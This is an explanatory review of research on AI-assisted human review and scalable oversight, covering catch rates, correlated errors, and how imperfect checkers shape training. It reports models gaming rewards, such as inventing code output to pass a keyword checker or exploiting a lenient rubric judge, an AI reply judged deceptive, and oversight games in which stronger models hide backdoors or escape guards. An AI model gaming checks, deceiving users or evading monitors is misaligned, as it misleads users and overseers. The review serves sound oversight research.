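A reviewer who lacks time, knowledge or attention may do better with an AI that points out possible errors. If such assistants improved as fast as the models they help to check, reviewers might catch the same share of errors even as the errors became subtler. But the assistant makes mistakes too, and it is often the same model that wrote the answer, or a similar one. Reviewers' average score may rise even while they catch fewer of the errors that the assistant itself makes, so a higher average isn't enough to show that the help works.

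### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help raters find flaws. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. These raters listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked without critiques. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

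A longer list doesn't necessarily contain more real flaws, since raters may have adopted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them (standard error of 5 points for each). The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted raters' criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted raters'. Because assisted raters made more criticisms, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The experiment doesn't show how often the critiques led raters to reject a good summary.

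People had planted those flaws, so the critic wasn't looking for its own mistakes. When the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, raters found something to criticise in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This suggests that a model can expose some of its own errors, but nobody checked whether the criticisms of these summaries were valid.

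The researchers also compared five models of different capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to critique, even when raters had found a flaw in them. The difficulty therefore wasn't just because larger models made fewer mistakes. This is some of the more direct evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to find. However, the critic was a model, and the flaws that remained in larger models' summaries may have been ones that were always hard to find.

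In these experiments, larger models' ability to critique summaries improved faster than their summaries became harder to critique, so the largest models were also the best at criticising their own work. The researchers had "no strong reason" to think this was a fundamental trend, and didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. They also found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed but couldn't say what was wrong with it, which is of little use to a rater. They saw no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models.

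### Better on average, worse where it matters

In their 2026 comparison of unaided people with Claude Sonnet, Shi and colleagues also tested help from much newer models than OpenAI's. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on the same 3,957 questions, including whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people answered each question without help, and at least three others answered it with each of two kinds of help:

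- Candidate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. The rater saw them in random order, without the model's confidence in them, and chose a final answer.
- Subtasks. Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit. The rater answered the rest. The model then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

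The table shows how often each group of three reached the correct answer by plurality vote. The researchers separated the questions that the assisting model got right on its own from the ones it got wrong. The figures for the questions it got right can be calculated from the other published numbers.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
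| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Model right, without help | 76% | 78% |
| Model right, with help | 84% | 89% |
| Model wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy and subtasks raised it slightly, but people with help gave far fewer correct answers to the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Of 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. People without help answered 127 of those correctly, and people with Sonnet's help answered only about 71.

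These figures aren't quite catch rates, because the raters weren't reviewing finished answers. The results for robot plans come closer, since raters accepted or refused each plan. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy rose on safe plans, so people with help were more willing to accept a plan whether or not it was safe.

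The results don't establish the effect of AI help in general. Shi and colleagues call the comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the results can't show which kind is better. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models whose errors define the table could search it for two of the eight question sets. This difference probably explains much of the worst result, a 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions with candidate answers.

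The researchers also picked questions that are hard for models. They left out question sets on which a test model scored 70% or more, including one on spotting backdoors in code where it scored 96%. In ordinary use a model would be wrong less often, so people would gain more from following it and lose less from missing its errors. They could still miss just as large a share of those errors.

### Why people follow a wrong assistant

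One of the questions about deception shows how the help could mislead raters. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the AI chose one that assumed the user was male. When the user asked for a definite answer about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information about it. The correct verdict was that this reply was deceptive, and all three people without help said so. Sonnet's candidate answers included that verdict but also an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong verdict.

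When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply obeying a recommendation. Probably either the argument for the wrong answer was more convincing, or the wrong answer would have appealed to people anyway.

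Subtasks can also steer raters. They were meant to leave the difficult parts of a question to the rater, but on the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. In one case, raters had to decide which of two replies a user had preferred. The subtasks were to judge which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had filled in the wrong reply for both. All three raters chose that reply, although they spent longer on the question than the raters without help, who all chose correctly. Raters who go through such a list may feel that they have checked the answer step by step, when they have only read the model's answer several times.

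Searching the web doesn't necessarily break the habit. In the larger of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

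Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants who confirmed some of them may have taken this as evidence for the conclusion. The research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

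Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others, and was no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

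Ten more people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Anyone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the model's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

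Following the model is reasonable, however. Suppose a person answers two-option questions correctly with probability h, an assistant does so with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is a(1 − h)/(a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)). Participants in the smaller of the two experiments were right 55% of the time before they consulted a model that was right 75% of the time. Here the assistant is right in 71% of disagreements, so a person with no other evidence gets the most answers right by always accepting its answer. They will then catch none of its errors. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, it is right in 94% of disagreements, so the person has even less reason to trust their own doubts. A more accurate assistant can therefore lower the catch rate on its own errors even if those errors are no more convincing than before.

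Earlier experiments by Bowman and colleagues (2022) were more encouraging, because people who could talk to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that successful participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy beats both the person and the model alone as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to spot a flawed argument, and its benefit will shrink as models learn more.

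### Assistants that share the model's mistakes

Using a different model as the assistant would help if the two models made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that mistakes had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between either model and unaided groups of three people. A correlation of 0 would mean that neither was more likely to be wrong when the other was, and 1 would mean that both were wrong on exactly the same questions.

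If two answerers are each wrong a share e of the time and their errors have a correlation of φ, both are wrong on a share e² + φe(1 − e) of the questions. When one is wrong, the probability that the other is right is therefore (1 − e)(1 − φ). With e at 35%, which is close to the error rates in the study, this gives:

| Second opinion from | Correlation of errors | Chance of being right when the model is wrong |
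|---|---|---|
| Someone with independent errors | 0 | 65% |
| A group of three people | 0.41 | 38% |
| Another model | 0.60 | 26% |

People were slightly less accurate than the models on average, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Replacing human reviewers with a more accurate model could therefore lower the share of errors caught. Help can also do harm by making people's mistakes more like the model's, as both kinds of help did here. Some of the overlap may have other causes, though. Everyone is more likely to get a difficult question wrong, and when the reference answer is mistaken, people and models who answer correctly are all marked wrong.

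Someone who kept the two opinions separate and always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between them, such as using whichever was more confident, but even the best rule in each setting did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than always using the more accurate of the two. Confidence was only a moderate guide to who was right. When one of Sonnet's correct answers and one of its wrong answers were picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the correct one about 73% of the time.

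### Errors that models find and people miss

An AI is useful to raters only if it can find errors they overlook, and in some fields models clearly can. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and models on flawed solutions in several subjects. GPT-4 wrote the medical answers, which were to exam questions that the researchers had chosen mainly because GPT-4 got them wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the Lojban arguments, which experts judged sentence by sentence. GPT-4 also drafted the flawed science solutions, and specialists rewrote most of them to make the mistakes subtler.

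| | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: one clinician | 44% | 8% |
| Medicine: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 5% |
| Medicine: o3-mini | 78% | 0% |
| Lojban: one expert | 87% | 1% |
| Lojban: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 30% |
| Lojban: o3-mini | 90% | 33% |
| Science: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% |
| Science: o3-mini | 96% | 44% |

On the medical answers, both models caught far more errors than single clinicians and raised fewer false alarms. They also named the same error as the reference explanation more often, in 54% of the flawed answers for Claude and 66% for o3-mini, compared with 34% for clinicians. However, some of the "missed errors" may have been differences of opinion, because the clinicians who helped to set the standard often disagreed with one another, and many had trained in Britain while the exam was American. For surgery, where at least two reviewers had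 agreed on each flaw, a majority vote of three clinicians caught 90% of the flawed sentences and o3-mini caught 85%.

In Lojban, the models flagged slightly more of the flawed sentences than the expert did, but they also flagged about a third of the correct ones. The expert was more accurate overall and explained the errors better, though the expert judged only a sample of the arguments, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. In science, the models also rejected over 40% of the correct solutions. A person using such a model would have to work out which of its objections were real, and for a difficult science problem that may take nearly as much expertise as checking the solution alone.

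Models and people both struggled to find the flaws in explanations that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In one test, GPT-4 had correctly judged whether programs were faulty but had given bad arguments. In 24% of cases, the best model identified the flaw that one programmer had described, and a second programmer did so in 26%. These rates were low partly because the programmers often objected to different things.

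The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. The experiment shows that some models could give a clinician useful information. But people and models worked separately, so it did not test whether the clinician would accept the right objections and ignore the wrong ones.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

The help that worked best in these studies left out the assistant's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

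The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The same kind of rule failed in the later study by Shi and colleagues. It may have worked here because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

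Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When the help included the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations improved people's accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the AI's verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same, people must have judged roughly 85% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly.

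Quotations can also mislead if the AI selects only ones that support a wrong conclusion. But they let readers draw their own conclusions, and a reader who notices that a quotation doesn't support a sentence can reject the sentence without having to dispute the AI's verdict. Quotations work best when somebody else has already written down the answer. There may be no source to quote for a new proof or a diagnosis that depends on one patient's history.

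As raters gained experience, the evidence also stopped helping them, and some kinds of help that included the AI's opinion made them worse at rating. A result from people's first hour with an assistant may therefore not apply to professionals who use one every day.

Sending people only the sentences that the AI is unsure about also means that no one checks the mistakes it makes confidently. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. It was confident about the other 125 or so, which means more than half of its mistakes would get through however good the help was.

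Another promising approach is to show people an argument for each possible answer. In the smaller experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had got exactly one of the four wrong when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each possible answer. They weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result also seems to conflict with those for Sonnet's candidate answers, which came with arguments too. This may be because people in the GPT-3.5 experiment could question the model for as long as they liked after reading the arguments.

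The model got 192 questions wrong across both halves of that experiment, and people answered 72 of them correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, and in 12 the person had guessed, made a slip or had some other source. In the other 40, or 21% of the model's errors, people found a contradiction in what it told them or pieced together the right answer from its replies. A model that is consistently wrong would give them fewer contradictions to find.

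There is little evidence that help from an AI assistant leads people to catch more of the assistant's own errors. Showing people arguments for both answers did so in one unplanned comparison. Critiques led programmers to report more bugs in model-written code and led people to criticise more of the summaries written by the critic model itself, but nobody established how many of the extra criticisms of the summaries were right. Where the assistant was wrong, search results and quotations left people's accuracy unchanged, while candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks lowered it.

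Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. This may not be enough, because the participants in *Confirmation bias* gave their own estimates first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. Keeping the independent judgement and sending every disagreement to another reviewer might work better. On the 2026 questions, Sonnet was right and people without help were wrong 15.5% of the time, and the reverse was true 12.7% of the time. The other reviewer would therefore have to examine at least 28% of the questions, and the people would be right in a little under half of the cases where one side was right.

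## What a lower catch rate does to human feedback

Developers use people's verdicts to decide which of two models is better and to train the next one. Missed errors make the verdicts less useful for both purposes, and so do false rejections. A single number combines the two:

J = 1 − miss rate − false rejection rate

Youden's index, J, is a reviewer's catch rate minus their false rejection rate. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer who approves wrong and right answers at the same rate, whether by tossing a coin or by approving everything, has a J of 0. J is negative if the reviewer approves wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

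### How many ratings a comparison takes

Suppose a model answers a share q of questions correctly, and reviewers have a miss rate m and a false rejection rate f. They approve q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m of its answers, which simplifies to m + qJ, where J = 1 − m − f. The gap between two models' approval rates is therefore only J times the gap in their accuracy. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/J².

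If the false rejection rate is 20%, raising the miss rate from 30% to 48% lowers J from 0.50 to 0.32. A developer needs about (0.50/0.32)² = 2.4 times as many ratings to detect the same difference between models. Wen and colleagues measured almost exactly these miss rates on programs before and after RLHF. The table compares a model that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time. It gives the number of ratings at which the difference in their approval rates is twice its standard error.

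| Reviewers | J | Difference in approval | Ratings per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 10 points | 150 |
| 30% misses, 20% false rejections | 0.50 | 5 points | 700 |
| 48% misses, 20% false rejections | 0.32 | 3.2 points | 1,570 |

The last step is slightly smaller than 2.4 because verdicts vary a little less when reviewers approve more of the answers.

When RLHF raters compare a right answer with a wrong one and pick the wrong one with probability e, J is 1 − 2e. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats error rates from 5% to 38% as realistic for human preference data. J would be 0.90 at the lowest rate and 0.24 at the highest, so the least reliable raters would have to make about 14 times as many comparisons as the most reliable ones.

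Comparing models by human approval assumes that reviewers judge both equally well. Suppose they approve 80% of correct answers from either model, but miss 30% of an older model's errors and 48% of a newer model's. An older model that is right 70% of the time would get 65% approval, and the newer model would match that when right only 53% of the time. If the newer model's accuracy were between 53% and 70%, it would get higher approval despite being less accurate, and collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident that it was better.

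### What it costs to find a rare error

The average time to catch one error is the time per review divided by the product of the error rate and the catch rate. At 10 minutes per review, catching one error takes about 48 minutes if 30% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. If 5% are wrong and reviewers catch 52%, it takes about 6.4 hours. Most of this eightfold increase comes from the model's improvement, which makes errors six times rarer. The lower catch rate lengthens the time by about a further third.

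Rejections also become less reliable as errors become rarer. If reviewers wrongly reject 20% of correct answers, then in 100 outputs from the first model they would reject 21 wrong answers and 14 right ones. In 100 outputs from the second, they would reject between two and three wrong answers and 19 right ones. Nearly nine in ten rejections of the second model's answers would be mistaken, so a developer who wanted a collection of only real errors would have to pay someone to check the rejections too.

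### Why training leaves the subtle errors

Training on reviewers' verdicts discourages the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose a model makes two types of error. Type A affects 20% of outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. Type B affects 5% of outputs, and reviewers catch 30%. If each round of training removes a share of each type equal to half its catch rate, it removes 45% of type A errors and 15% of type B errors.

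| Per 100 outputs | Type A | Type B | All errors | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 25 | 78% | 5.5 |
| After one round | 11 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 73% | 4.1 |
| After two rounds | 6.1 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 68% | 3.1 |
| After three rounds | 3.3 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 61% | 2.5 |

The average catch rate falls from 78% to 61%, although no error has become subtler. Users are better off, because fewer than half as many errors now go undetected. But further progress slows. After ten rounds, nearly all the remaining errors would be of type B, and the catch rate would be about 33%.

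Models also have more trouble catching errors by stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check solutions written by 15 models. Stronger writers' solutions contained fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and checkers rejected a smaller share of their wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a fall in that share from 68% to 17% for one checker. Sorting probably doesn't explain all of this, because the stronger writers also made different errors, tending to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of a solution. Their errors may also have been on harder problems.

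### Errors that feedback rewards

J can differ between types of error. If reviewers reject 20% of right answers, J is 0.7 for type A and 0.1 for type B. If they catch a third type, C, only 10% of the time, they approve 90% of these wrong answers but only 80% of right ones. J is then −0.1, and training on their verdicts makes type C more common.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and the attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. In this analysis, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ, where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is negative, p rises towards one, and if J is zero, p drifts in no consistent direction. When J is 0.5, training takes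 about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. The number of steps grows as 1/J rather than 1/J² because the formula describes the average update and leaves out the random variation that makes two models hard to compare.

To test this, Gupta and Joshi trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The kind of mistake also mattered somewhat. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

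Human raters can also have a negative J. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If about half of the answers were right, their J fell from roughly 0.14 to −0.17. Another round of training on their verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

More ratings help when each rater makes mistakes at random. Suppose eleven raters judge an answer independently and the majority decides. If each has a 70% chance of catching the error, the majority catches it 92% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, as with type B, the majority catches it 8% of the time. Recording how many raters objected would work better. About 30% would object to a type B error and 20% to a right answer, so the difference would show with enough ratings. For type C, only 10% would object, fewer than for a right answer, so extra ratings would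 confirm the preference for the wrong answer.

Raters' mistakes can also have a common cause outside the answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgements in ways that carry over into the reward model. AI help may be another cause, since it made people's mistakes more like the model's. Shi and colleagues warn that feedback may then reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour even after human review.

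Experiments with programs in place of human raters show that the effect of mistakes depends heavily on their pattern. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for all its attempts at a problem. Reversing 20% of the results at random lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Because the reversals were random each time, the model could not learn to exploit a consistent error. When a small language model judged the programs instead, the trained model's best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 with real tests. Later in training, the judge's scores kept rising while the scores on real tests fell. With a larger judge, the best score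 was 0.87. Each judge was used in only one training run.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals, using a checker with a deliberate blind spot. It was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

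The checker's initial J doesn't predict whether it will ruin the training. A checker that accepts very few wrong answers at the start can still do so, because the model learns to produce the wrong answers it accepts. In another test, a checker that accepted numbers slightly off on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted errors on both sides, even though it initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

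False rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

The models were small, the task was easy, and the flaws were artificial. People are also less predictable than a keyword filter. But the programs in Wen and colleagues' study that passed a rater's few simple tests fit the same description.

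### Fewer answers, more expert time

The precision of a comparison depends on nJ², where n is the number of ratings, so with a fixed budget, spending k times as much on each rating is worthwhile if it multiplies J by more than √k. For example, reviewers can do 600 ten-minute reviews or 200 half-hour reviews in 100 hours. If J is 0.32 for the ten-minute reviews, the half-hour reviews are the better choice if they raise it above 0.55. An increase of that proportion is hard to achieve when J is already high, and extra time doesn't always raise J. When J is only 0.1, as for type B, one perfect verdict is worth a hundred ordinary ones, and for type C no number of ordinary verdicts is enough.

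Experts are most valuable for the errors that ordinary raters rarely catch, but it is hard to know in advance which answers contain them. A developer could send experts a random sample of answers, which is expensive when errors are rare, or only the answers that raters disagree about, which leaves out the errors that every rater misses.

Letting raters decline to judge can reduce the number of ratings needed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends a "cannot judge" option, realistic time allowances and pay that doesn't penalise careful work. Suppose a rater has a J of 0.8 on half of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. The average J is 0.4, so nJ² is 100 × 0.4² = 16. If the rater skips the questions they would guess on, nJ² is 50 × 0.8² = 32, which is twice as much information from half as many ratings. However, the developer then gets no feedback on the skipped questions,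 which are probably the ones where errors are hardest to see.

A few reliable verdicts can also limit the damage from a bad checker. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. In the milder cases, doing this in one step out of ten recovered most of the training progress. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to do it in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the bad behavior and learned to combine it with correct answers. If expert review works the same way, occasional audits would protect well against a mild blind spot but poorly against a severe one.

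Some developers have moved part of this work from people to models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which explains how the AI developer Skywork built its reward models, describes language models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators for maths and coding. It also reports that for some prompts, non-experts couldn't easily tell which answer was better, and that different models had strong biases of their own. Replacing raters with a model may therefore reduce random mistakes but add systematic ones. In other projects, experts write down what a good answer needs instead of judging each answer, as the physicians did for HealthBench. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system that uses criteria written by experts to train models to follow complex instructions.

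### Rubrics

Once someone has written a rubric, a model can apply it to any number of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. The basic reward works much like a HealthBench score. Each essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7 and each optional one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9. Their best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

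| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. Reference answers let experts cover more attempts in the same time. The model made 16 attempts at each question, so an hour spent on one reference answer comes to less than four minutes per attempt, and that time doesn't increase when errors become rare.

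GPT-4o-mini, the judge in these training runs, is easy to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used it to train a model on medical questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. Early on, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for. By the end, they rejected 65%. Typically, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or only touched on the right topic. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

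A better judge can't make up for a gap in the rubric, though. Gupta and Joshi report that even with the stronger judge, evaluators who didn't see the rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. If no criterion covers an error, a wrong answer scores as well as a right one, so J is 0. If the error tends to come with extra material that meets other criteria, J is negative.

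*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't settle on a template that satisfies them all. This should make the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Tests and proof checkers

Where a program can check the answer, getting each extra verdict takes very little effort. On a set of maths problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model checking answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.50. The rule-based checker's errors were also less harmful, because most were failures to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format.

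Software tests make the opposite mistake more often. In one audit in the review, a program that searched for loopholes found a code change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. An automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, but the tests that a model wrote for these repairs rejected the correct solution 61.9% of the time, so someone still has to check the tests.

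Proof checking depends on a correct formal statement. An audit of five collections of formal maths problems flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were empty, which makes a model look better than it is, and others were impossible to prove.

The main drawback of automatic checking is that it covers only part of what people want from an answer. A program can't yet confirm that a medical reply suits a particular patient, and rewarding only a correct final answer can make the solution harder to read. Developers can combine automatic checks with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a system that used checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than with either alone.

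### When the model is much stronger than the reviewer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. Language models played four games in which one model, the guard, tries to stop another or detect its deception. General ability was measured by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so a model rated 400 points below another would win about 9% of votes against it.

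Skill at overseeing doesn't exactly match general ability, so the researchers fitted separate ratings for each role in each game. They estimated how likely a guard is to succeed against a model 400 points stronger. The guard could use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The estimates assume the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
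|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who picks at random is right in half of the debates, so even the best result is close to chance. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

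The guards in these games were models, and their opponents had instructions to outwit them, so the percentages don't measure how often people catch ordinary errors. The researchers also didn't run the chains. They estimated the percentages from lines fitted to the results of single games. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to fool the guard than one from a weaker model.

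In the other three games, guards gained more from extra ability than their opponents did. If both sides improved equally, oversight would get easier. Human reviewers improve far more slowly than models, so the gap between them keeps growing unless better tools compensate.
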